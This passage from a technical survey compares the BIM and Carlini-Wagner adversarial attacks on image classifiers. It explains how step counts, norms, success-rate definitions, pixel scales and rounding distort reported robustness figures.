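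No fixed c suits both parts of that curve. If the objective uses the plain L2 distance, a small step lowers it only when c times the gradient of the penalty is greater than 1. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore needs a c of about a million to start moving, but only about 2 near the boundary. With c at a million, the penalty near the boundary is about half a million times too heavy, and the attack almost ignores distance. The final objective squares the distance, so a tiny first step lowers it for any positive c, but this hardly helps. With c = 1 and a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, the optimiser would settle after moving less than a millionth of a unit.

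Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. When the target is very improbable, the usual targeted cross-entropy, −log p(t | x′), has a slope of nearly −1 with respect to the target's logit, so the slope does not vanish. This is consistent with its 100% success rate. Rony and colleagues point out that cross-entropy has no upper bound, so it can dominate the distance term. They add that when the attack pushes away from the correct label, the loss starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to choose a learning rate, which scales the optimiser's steps.

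Defensive distillation makes the problem worse. It increases the logits about a hundredfold, and the softmax then gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds the gradient to exactly zero. L-BFGS with cross-entropy makes no progress on a distilled network, but the same optimiser works with a logit-based penalty. BIM's sign step works with a very small gradient but not with a zero gradient, so distillation can also make BIM look weaker than it is.

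### Running cost

In the comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 searches over c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, while BIM takes ten steps at a budget of 8. Yet they estimated that their attack was only about ten times slower than BIM, which they call iterative gradient sign, though they also repeated BIM over many budgets to find the smallest one that worked. Their L2 code attacks hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which made it 10 to 100 times faster. They declined to publish exact times because not all the attacks had this speedup, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

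*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) timed the attacks on 100 images per dataset. BIM was untargeted, while the Carlini-Wagner attacks targeted the next class in the list. The last two columns are for the L-infinity and L0 versions, which Carlini and Wagner published alongside the L2 attack.

| Seconds per image | BIM | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
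| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.3 | 51.2 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 225 | 367 |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 20.6 | 211 | 608 |

The L2 attack took about 30 times as long as BIM on MNIST, 52 times on CIFAR-10 and 103 times on ImageNet. In a fuller run, Rony and colleagues allowed nine searches of 10,000 steps each, ending each one early if it stopped improving. This took over 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged about 21,000 gradient computations per image.

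### Settings that inflate the reported size

Many experimenters shorten the attack to save computation. Rony and colleagues measured the effect with untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. They compared the full setting with two that allowed at most 100 steps, and tuned the learning rate and the starting c separately for each short setting.

| Mean L2 size | 4 searches of 25 steps | 1 search of 100 steps | 9 searches of 10,000 steps |
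|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.74 | 1.59 | 1.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.192 | 0.173 | 0.154 |
| ImageNet | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

On ImageNet, the shortest searches gave perturbations more than three times as large as those from the full run, although the attack succeeded on every image in all three settings. A 100% success rate therefore does not show that the attack has run long enough, and reporting only the perturbation size from the shortest searches would overstate the network's robustness.

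Harder targets also reduce the success rate. When Rony and colleagues aimed for the most difficult class on MNIST, four searches of 25 steps succeeded on 69.9% of images, with a mean perturbation size of 5.01. One search of 100 steps succeeded on 31.7%, with a mean of 2.61. The full attack succeeded on 100% with a mean of 2.54, so the single search would look nearly as good if only the means were compared.

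*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) shows that running the attack for too few steps can make a defence look stronger than it is. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, seemed to give considerable protection to networks whose weights and activations take only two values when the attack ran for 10 to 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, the benefit was within the margin of random error. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the Adam optimizer came within 5% of its best result by 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so 1,000 is a more defensible minimum than 100.

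A small learning rate and few steps limit how much the attack can change the image. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses 10 steps with a step size of 0.01, and varies the attack's strength by changing the number of searches over c. If the optimiser is Adam, each step changes w by roughly 0.01, so ten steps change it by about 0.1. That moves a mid-grey pixel by about 13 grey levels out of 255, and a nearly black pixel with a value of 0.02 by about one level. If every search restarts from the original image, adding searches improves c but does not let the pixels move any further.

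The starting value of c matters when there are few searches. For MNIST, *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) starts at 100 and allows seven searches of 200 steps. If the attack succeeds every time and each success halves c, the seventh search uses c = 1.56. On Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, perturbations grew once c passed 1, so the attack could stop before it reached the best values of c.

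Different implementations of the same attack can also give significantly different results, as *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found in a comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Many implementations return the last image the optimiser reached, even if an earlier one was closer to the original. Cinà and colleagues recommend limiting attacks by the number of forward and backward passes through the network, not by iterations, because an internal search such as the one over c multiplies the passes.

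Even a long, well-tuned run gives only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that would work. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make this point about all distance-minimising attacks and suggest taking the smallest result for each image across several attacks. For example, on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, the perturbations from the full Carlini-Wagner run in Rony and colleagues' tests averaged 2.08 in L2 norm. Taking the smallest perturbation for each image across three attacks lowered the average to 1.69.

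One of those three was Rony and colleagues' own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). It shrinks the allowed distance whenever the current image fools the classifier and enlarges it otherwise, so it has no c to search for. On ImageNet, DDN's perturbations had an average distance of 0.36 after 1,000 steps, against 0.47 for the full Carlini-Wagner run. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists DDN, but not the Carlini-Wagner attack, among the four attacks that performed best across its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests.

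### The L0 and L-infinity versions

Results reported for "the CW attack" are not always for the L2 version. The L0 and L∞ versions minimise different distances and use different procedures.

The L0 version minimises the number of pixels that change. That count has no useful gradient, so this version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, allowing fewer pixels to change each time. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of the penalty at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed. It then finds the pixel that contributed least, restores its original value, and bars it from changing again. When the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels, the L0 version returns the last successful image.

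The L-infinity version minimises the largest change to any pixel value. Carlini and Wagner first tried putting ‖δ‖∞ in place of the L2 term, with poor results. The gradient of that term acts only on the pixel with the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, only the first comes under pressure to shrink. The second can then grow past it, and the search swings back and forth between the two. The working version penalises every change above a threshold τ (tau):

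minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. If a search succeeds with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the solution it found. Otherwise it stops. Bringing τ below 8/255 takes 33 reductions, which helps explain the long running times that Xu and colleagues recorded.

This version is also hard to tune. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) allowed 2,000 steps for every combination of image, c and τ. The attack worked reliably only with a learning rate of 0.01/c, which offsets the effect of a large c on step size. Because the attack required so much computation, the paper tested it on only 100 images, ten from each class.

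## Putting both attacks on the same scale

BIM might fool a classifier on 70% of the images at a budget of 8, while the Carlini-Wagner attack fools it on all of them with a mean L2 size of 0.5. These figures aren't enough to tell which attack did better, so an experimenter has to choose one of two protocols and run both attacks under it.

In the fixed-budget protocol, researchers set epsilon and measure the success rate within it. In the smallest-size protocol, they search for the smallest perturbation that works on each image and report the mean or median size. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, call the two kinds of perturbation "constrained" and "optimized".

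Both protocols can use the same measurements. Let dᵢ be the smallest size at which an attack fools the classifier on image i, or infinity if it never does. With N images, the success rate at a budget ε is:

S(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ ≤ ε) / N

Suppose an attack succeeds on four of five images, with smallest perturbation sizes of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Its success rate is 40% at a budget of 0.4, 60% at 0.5 and 80% at 1. The median size across all five images is 0.5, which is also the budget at which the success rate passes 50%. Cinà and colleagues note this link but warn that a success rate at one budget cannot be compared directly with a median from another paper.

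### Converting BIM and Carlini-Wagner results

Finding the smallest epsilon at which BIM succeeds requires a search. Suppose the candidates are the whole grey levels from 1 to 16, and the attack works at 16. A binary search might fail at 8, succeed at 12, fail at 10 and succeed at 11, giving a smallest size of 11 after four more runs. Dong and colleagues searched this way. They used 20 iterations per white-box run, so four runs take 80 gradient computations per image. Their step size increased with epsilon. Carlini and Wagner also searched over epsilon when they tested BIM, but they kept the step at 1/256 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a larger epsilon needs more iterations.

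A binary search is reliable only if an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one, which BIM does not guarantee. If BIM succeeds at 6 but fails at 8, the search above never tries 6. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses a safer method, running each fixed-budget attack at several budgets and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is easier to convert. The experimenter runs it once with κ = 0, measures each perturbation, and counts a success only if the size is within the budget. An image that needed a perturbation of L2 size 0.7 is a success at a budget of 1 and a failure at 0.5. Dong and colleagues do this by replacing any example that exceeds the budget with the original image. One run is enough for every budget because the experimenter can sort the sizes and count how many fall within each budget, as Carlini, Athalye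 and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

The Carlini-Wagner success rate means little without a limit on perturbation size, since an attack with no limit should always succeed. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the perturbation size instead, or setting a size threshold and stating it.

Both attacks must also use the same norm. For an L2 comparison, BIM should take the L2 steps described earlier, and the search should run over an L2 budget. If the experimenter instead runs ordinary BIM and measures the perturbation's L2 size afterwards, that size may be larger than necessary, because ordinary BIM isn't designed to keep it small. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) searches over epsilon for BIM and over the weighting constant for Carlini-Wagner, and reports both norms for each attack, which at least lets readers see the difference.

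### Curves of success against budget

Plotting S(ε) against the budget gives a curve that rises as the budget grows. Many papers instead plot accuracy, which falls. Scionis and colleagues argue that this curve should be the main tool of a robustness evaluation. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of the 22 robustness papers it counted at three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget, which is a single point on the curve.

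Comparing results at a single perturbation size can be misleading because curves can cross. Dong and colleagues ran untargeted BIM on two defended CIFAR-10 networks. The first was trained with Convex, a method that mathematically guarantees some robustness. The second, random self-ensemble (RSE), averages its predictions over random noise. Perturbation sizes are L-infinity distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

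| Network | Accuracy, clean images | Median smallest size | Accuracy at a budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |

RSE looks more robust by median perturbation, but Convex looks more robust at the fixed budget of 8/255 (0.031). The medians cover all the images and appear to count those the network misclassified from the start as needing no perturbation. If so, RSE's accuracy falls to 50% at 0.018, where Convex's is already below 50%, and their accuracy curves cross somewhere between 0.018 and 0.031. Both measures are valid, but a paper that reported only one would not show this crossing.

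The area under the accuracy curve condenses it into one number. If the classifier is right on every clean image, the area up to a limit ε₀ equals the mean smallest size, with every failure and every larger size counted as ε₀. For the five images above and a limit of 1, it is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1)/5 = 0.58. A smaller area means a stronger attack. Cinà and colleagues turn the area into an "optimality" score by comparing it with that of an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image:

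optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images, A is the attack's area and A* is the best attack's area. ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. If A* were 0.40 in the example, the score would be 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. An attack that matches the best attack on every image scores 1.

A curve also helps expose faulty attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise extending it until success reaches 100% and checking that success never falls as the budget grows. An impossibly large perturbation size is another sign of a fault. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so no network can have a median smallest perturbation above 9.

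### Why each attack wins in its own norm

A small linear classifier shows how the choice of norm can decide the comparison. It takes four pixels as input, with weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1. Its score is the weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. The example input has a score of 0.9, so an attack has to lower the score by 0.9 to reach the boundary and by slightly more to cross it. No pixel in the input is near 0 or 1.

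BIM moves every pixel by the same amount ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by (4 + 2 + 2 + 1)ε = 9ε, so ε must be 0.10. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so no other perturbation of this L-infinity size lowers the score more. The L2 size is √(4 × 0.10²) = 0.20.

The smallest L2 perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. The squared weights add up to 25, so the changes are 0.9/25 = 0.036 times the weights, or 0.144, 0.072, 0.072 and 0.036, all downwards. Together, these changes lower the score by 0.576 + 0.144 + 0.144 + 0.036 = 0.9. An ideal run of the Carlini-Wagner attack would find this perturbation.

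| Perturbation | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Best sign perturbation | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best L2 perturbation | 0.144 | 0.18 |

Each perturbation succeeds when the budget is set in the norm it minimises. Only the sign perturbation succeeds within an L-infinity budget of 0.12, and only the L2 perturbation succeeds within an L2 budget of 0.19. Clipping the L2 perturbation to fit the L-infinity budget doesn't make it succeed, because cutting its largest change from 0.144 to 0.12 leaves a total reduction of 0.804, which is too little. Petrov and Hospedales clip both attacks' finished images to equal L-infinity limits, which puts the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack at this kind of disadvantage.

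There is no exact conversion between the norms, but there are limits. If no pixel value changes by more than ‖δ‖∞, each of the n squared changes is at most ‖δ‖∞², so their sum is at most n‖δ‖∞². The sum is also at least as large as the biggest squared change. Taking square roots gives:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The sign perturbation above reaches the upper limit, since √4 × 0.10 = 0.20. For real images, the limits are far apart:

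| Input | Pixel values, n | √n | Largest L2 size at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 28 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 colour | 268,203 | about 518 | 16.2 |

A CIFAR-10 perturbation with an L2 size of 0.5 could have an L-infinity size anywhere from 0.009, if it changes every value equally, to 0.5, if it changes only one. A paper that gives only one norm therefore leaves a wide range of possible values for the other. This range is more useful for checking published figures. A CIFAR-10 paper that limits BIM to 8/255 and reports a mean L2 size of 3 must contain a mistake or use a different pixel scale for each number.

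### Failures that drop out of the average

Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 images with a mean perturbation size of 0.5, and attack B succeeds on all 100 with a mean of 0.9. If B also averages 0.5 on the 60 images where A succeeded, its overall mean is higher only because it includes the other 40, where A failed and B needed 1.5 on average.

Carlini and Wagner's comparison of penalties includes a real example. The table adds results for the easiest and hardest targets to the earlier results for random targets. It shows the mean perturbation size over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. As before, the sizes may be squared L2 distances.

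| Penalty | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Logit margin | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

With the probability margin, the mean perturbation size falls as the task gets harder because the attack succeeds on fewer cases, probably the easy ones, and not because it becomes more efficient. For the hardest target, the worse penalty would seem to need less than half the change if the means were compared without the success rates.

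A mean perturbation size can mislead when the success rate is below 100% or isn't reported. One remedy is to compare the attacks only on images where both succeed, which gives 0.5 for both A and B, and to report the success rates separately. Another is to count each failure as a fixed size at least as large as any successful perturbation. If failures count as 2, A's mean becomes (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 2)/100 = 1.1, which is worse than B's. A median that treats failures as infinitely large also works if the attack succeeds on more than half the images. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compares L2 attacks by their medians and draws no line for an attack that succeeds on less than 50% of images.

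### Mismatched images and goals

An untargeted attack can "succeed" with a perturbation of size zero on an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, 20% of the perturbation sizes for the easiest target will be zero. The mean over the correctly classified images is then 25% larger than the mean over all images. To avoid this effect on ImageNet, they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly.

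Comparing success rates from different papers can rank two attacks in the wrong order if the papers count success differently. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and attack A fools it on 40 of them and attack B on 44. One paper counts every wrong label among the 100 images and reports 60% for A. Another counts only the 80 and reports 55% for B. A seems stronger although it fooled the network less often. Dong and colleagues use both denominators in one paper, dividing untargeted successes by the number of correctly classified images and targeted successes by the number of all images. If a curve of success rate against perturbation budget starts above 0% at a budget of zero, it includes images the network misclassified before the attack.

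Comparing a targeted run with an untargeted one can be more misleading. In the table above, the mean perturbation size for the logit margin triples from the easiest target to the hardest, with the same attack and network. If one paper runs BIM untargeted and another runs the Carlini-Wagner attack toward a random class, the Carlini-Wagner attack can look worse even if it is better at both tasks. Signs of this mismatch are a target label in only one attack's loss or different definitions of success.

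Running each attack against every wrong class, as described earlier, puts both on the untargeted task. This takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 ImageNet classes. If the sample misses the easiest class, the resulting perturbation size is too large. Carlini and colleagues recommend running the ordinary untargeted version as well.

### Pixel scales and unequal tuning

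Confusing the 0-to-255 scale with the 0-to-1 scale changes a size by a factor of 255, which is usually easy to spot. On the 0-to-1 scale, no L-infinity size can exceed 1 and no L2 size can exceed √n. The factor of 2 between the −1-to-1 and 0-to-1 scales is harder to notice. An L2 size of 0.9 on the −1-to-1 scale is 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale, so it is smaller than a size of 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, although it looks larger. Readers have to find the input range in the description of the preprocessing.

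Dividing the L2 size by √n, where n is the number of input values, causes similar confusion. Dong and colleagues use an undivided L2 budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where their networks take inputs of different sizes, they divide by √n and set the budget to √0.001, or about 0.032. For a 299×299 color image, that is an undivided L2 size of 16.4. The CIFAR-10 budget would be 0.018 if divided the same way. The ImageNet budget therefore allows larger changes by either measure, although the reported number is about thirty times smaller.

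Tuning is harder to equalise because the attacks have different settings. Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude. They also cite a 10% reduction in distortion from random starting points. The two L2 sizes in the linear example differed by only 10%, so using random starting points for just one attack could hide or reverse a gap like that.

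One attack may need more computation than the other to reach its best result, even if both get the same number of passes through the network, as Cinà and colleagues recommend. Dong and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 100 iterations, but in Carlini and Wagner's tests, the Adam optimizer usually came close to its best result at 1,000. Dong and colleagues' curves for this attack may therefore make networks look more robust than a longer run would.

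*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* reports a median L2 perturbation size of 3.24 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.15 for the paper's own attack on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. Taking 3.24 as the network's true limit would overestimate its robustness almost threefold. Part of the gap may come from the Carlini-Wagner settings, because Rony and colleagues' long run of that attack averaged 2.08 on a similar network. However, a mean and a median from different tests are not directly comparable.

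The choice of library can matter as much as the settings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* reports that APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, had an optimality score of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. To check for unequal tuning, an experimenter can double the iterations of both attacks. If only one improves, the original comparison favoured the other. In a published comparison, a full list of settings for one attack and "default parameters" for the other is a sign of unequal tuning.

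### Rounding to whole pixel values

Ordinary BIM with a step of one grey level and a whole-number budget keeps every pixel value a whole number, so saving its result as an 8-bit file changes nothing. The Carlini-Wagner attack treats pixel values as continuous, so comparisons that ignore rounding tend to favour it. In Rony and colleagues' full run on ImageNet, the attack's perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 0.47. If a perturbation of that size were spread evenly over a 299×299 input, it would change each value by less than a quarter of a grey level, and rounding would restore the original image exactly. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the changes survive rounding.

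Carlini and Wagner round each pixel value in the finished image to the nearest integer. If the rounded image is no longer classified as the target class, they use a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time until it is. They report that this search never failed, and their success rates are for images after rounding and any repair.

For the linear classifier, the best L2 perturbation lowers the four pixels by 36.72, 18.36, 18.36 and 9.18 grey levels. If the original pixels are whole levels, rounding makes the changes 37, 18, 18 and 9. The score then falls by 4 × 37 + 2 × 18 + 2 × 18 + 9 = 229, but it has to fall by 0.9 × 255 = 229.5, so the attack fails. The repair lowers the last pixel by one more level, which brings the total to 230, and the attack works again. The L2 size rises only from 0.1800 to 0.1804.

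Some reported sizes appear to have been measured before rounding. A mean L-infinity size below one grey level, or 0.0039, is suspicious unless many of the images needed no change. Carlini and Wagner report a mean of 0.002 for the L-infinity version of their attack on a distilled CIFAR-10 network with the easiest targets. After rounding, the mean could be that low only if about half the images needed no change. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 20% of images, so unless the distilled one was much worse, the figure is either a misprint or was measured before rounding.

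## Results with full access to the model

When the attacker has the model's weights and perturbation size is not limited, both attacks succeed on nearly every image that an undefended network classifies correctly. White-box comparisons of the two therefore look mainly at perturbation size. Success rates are more informative on defended networks, where one attack may fail completely while the other still works.

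### Carlini and Wagner's comparison

Carlini and Wagner attacked three networks: one for MNIST with 99.5% accuracy, one for CIFAR-10 with 80%, and a ready-trained Inception v3 for ImageNet. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. For BIM, they searched over epsilon with a fixed step of 1/256 and kept the smallest epsilon that produced the target class. They counted a success however much the image had changed. These are the results for randomly chosen targets, on the 0-to-1 scale:

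| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, mean L2 size | BIM, mean L-infinity size | BIM, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 0.19 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.014 | 100% |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.01 | 99% |

The L2 attack succeeded on 100% of images in all three datasets. The paper reports the L2 attack's perturbation sizes only in the L2 norm and BIM's only in the L-infinity norm, so it contains no direct comparison of the two attacks. Carlini and Wagner instead compare BIM with the L-infinity version of their attack. The next table gives the mean L-infinity perturbation sizes from that comparison, with BIM's figure before the slash and the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack's after it.

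| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0078 / 0.0092 | 0.014 / 0.013 | 0.023 / 0.019 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.01 / 0.006 | 0.03 / 0.01 |

For ImageNet, the easiest-target column gives the paper's untargeted results, and the hardest-target column gives its results for the least likely class. Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks find closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks for every distance and dataset, but in their own results BIM's perturbations are about 15% smaller for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, and the two attacks tie on untargeted ImageNet.

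BIM does worse relative to the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack as the target class gets harder to reach. The gap is largest on ImageNet, where BIM needs three times the L-infinity perturbation for the least likely class and fails on 2% of images. BIM's fixed step may explain part of this gap, because a step of 1/256 is about one grey level and the Carlini-Wagner attack needs an average of only 1.5 levels for a random ImageNet target. A smaller step would let BIM search these small perturbation sizes more finely.

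Carlini and Wagner also claim that they can give an ImageNet image any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Changing the lowest bit shifts a pixel value by one grey level, or 0.0039. The mean perturbation for untargeted attacks is 0.004, or about one level, but the means for random and least likely targets are about 1.5 and 2.6 levels. On average, one level is therefore enough to cause some error but not to produce a chosen label.

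BIM had a 99% success rate on Inception v3, whereas in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments it left about a quarter of ImageNet images correctly classified at a budget of 16 grey levels. The difference is probably due to the loss. The version with the 99% success rate pushes the image towards a target class, as does Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class version, which left only 0.7% of images correctly classified at the same budget.

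Carlini and Wagner compare their L2 attack with DeepFool, the strongest earlier L2 attack in their paper. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats. Because DeepFool is untargeted, they compare it with their own results for the easiest target. DeepFool's perturbations had a mean L2 size of 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, against 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 for their attack.

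L2 sizes are also hard to compare across datasets because the inputs have different numbers of values. For a random target, the mean L2 size is 0.96 on ImageNet, almost three times the 0.33 on CIFAR-10, but an ImageNet input has 87 times as many values. Dividing by the square root of the number of values gives a root-mean-square change of 16 grey levels on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet.

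### Estimating BIM's L2 size

The bound between the norms gives the largest L2 size that BIM's perturbations could have had in this comparison. This is arithmetic from the published means, not a measurement by Carlini and Wagner:

| Dataset | BIM, mean L-infinity size | √n | Largest possible mean L2 size | Carlini-Wagner L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.19 | 28 | 5.3 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.014 | 55.4 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
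| ImageNet | 0.01 | 518 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

BIM's perturbations could therefore have been up to 2.4 times as large in L2 norm as the L2 attack's on CIFAR-10, and up to 5.4 times as large on ImageNet. BIM reaches these upper limits only if every pixel value moves by the full epsilon, so the limits alone don't show that its perturbations were larger.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) measured both norms for both attacks in *EAD*. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 correctly classified images each and networks modelled on Carlini and Wagner's. For ImageNet, they used 100 correctly classified images and Inception v3, with nine wrong classes as targets. Every attack in the next table had a 100% success rate with random targets, so no failures distort the averages. The last row for each dataset is the version of BIM that takes L2 steps within an L2 budget.

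| Dataset | Attack | Mean L2 size | Mean L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 1.97 | 0.514 |
| MNIST | BIM | 3.47 | 0.227 |
| MNIST | BIM, L2 version | 2.41 | 0.561 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 0.680 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM, L2 version | 0.489 | 0.054 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | BIM | 2.08 | 0.010 |
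| ImageNet | BIM, L2 version | 2.36 | 0.086 |

Ordinary BIM's perturbations are 1.7 to 2.9 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's in L2 norm, but the Carlini-Wagner attack's are 2.3 to 3 times as large as BIM's in L-infinity norm. Real networks thus follow the same pattern as the four-pixel linear example. On CIFAR-10, the average BIM perturbation fits within the common L-infinity budget of 8/255 but exceeds an L2 budget of 0.5. The reverse is true of the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation.

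BIM's measured L2 sizes are 55% of the largest possible value on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on ImageNet. The figures for FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full epsilon in one step, are 73%, 91% and 98%, although the ImageNet figure is based on the 3% of cases where FGSM succeeded. Both attacks are limited on MNIST because most pixels are black and cannot get any darker, so many of them cannot move in the direction the gradient indicates.

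The rest of BIM's shortfall comes from pixels that change direction between steps. Chen and colleagues ran ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel's total change reaches ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction.

BIM's estimated L2 perturbation sizes are about 2.9 on MNIST, 0.53 on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on ImageNet, or 1.6 to 2.2 times those of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. These estimates come from applying BIM's percentages to Carlini and Wagner's comparison, and they are rough because the two papers used different step sizes.

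### Both attacks on an L2 budget

The next table compares mean L2 perturbation sizes from Chen and colleagues for the Carlini-Wagner attack (before the slash) and the L2 version of BIM (after it).

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 / 1.54 | 1.97 / 2.41 | 2.64 / 3.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.209 / 0.223 | 0.392 / 0.489 | 0.546 / 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 0.511 / 0.950 | 0.705 / 2.36 | 0.969 / 4.06 |

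On CIFAR-10, BIM's mean perturbation is 7% larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's for the easiest target and 51% larger for the hardest. An untargeted test, which is closest to the easiest-target column, would therefore show a much smaller difference between the attacks than a targeted one. The means exclude failed attacks, but this hardly affects them because BIM succeeded on 96% of the hardest ImageNet cases and on at least 99.8% of all the others.

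The ImageNet figures probably overstate the Carlini-Wagner attack's advantage, because the L2 version of BIM did a poor job of finding small perturbations. For random targets, its perturbations have a mean L2 size of 2.36, which is larger than the 2.08 of ordinary BIM, even though ordinary BIM is designed for a different norm.

This may be due to how Chen and colleagues divided the computation. They used slightly more gradient computations per image for BIM (10,000) than for the Carlini-Wagner attack (9,000). But they ran BIM for ten steps at each of 1,000 values of epsilon, and the Carlini-Wagner attack for 1,000 steps at each of nine values of c. A binary search needs about ten runs to find one value of epsilon among 1,000, so with the same total computation they could have run BIM for about 1,000 steps each time.

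The Carlini-Wagner attack also sometimes produced perturbations slightly larger than necessary. Chen and colleagues minimised the same objective with an optimiser that works directly on the pixels, without the tanh variable. This reduced the mean L2 perturbation for the hardest MNIST targets from 2.64 to 2.51, about 5%, but left the mean for random CIFAR-10 targets at 0.392.

Chen and colleagues' elastic-net attack adds a penalty on L1 size, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, to the Carlini-Wagner objective. On ImageNet with random targets, one setting succeeded in 100% of cases and reduced the mean L1 size from 232 to 69, but raised the L2 size from 0.705 to 1.56 and the L-infinity size from 0.03 to 0.238. They conclude that L2 and L-infinity sizes are not enough to evaluate a network's robustness.

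### How far the sizes carry over to other networks

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020), in *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm*, give both norms for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, though not for BIM. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset with ten searches over c of 500 steps each, and chose the settings so that more steps would not reduce the L2 size any further. On their ordinary networks, the mean L2 and L-infinity sizes were:

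| Dataset | Mean L2 size | Mean L-infinity size | L-infinity ÷ L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

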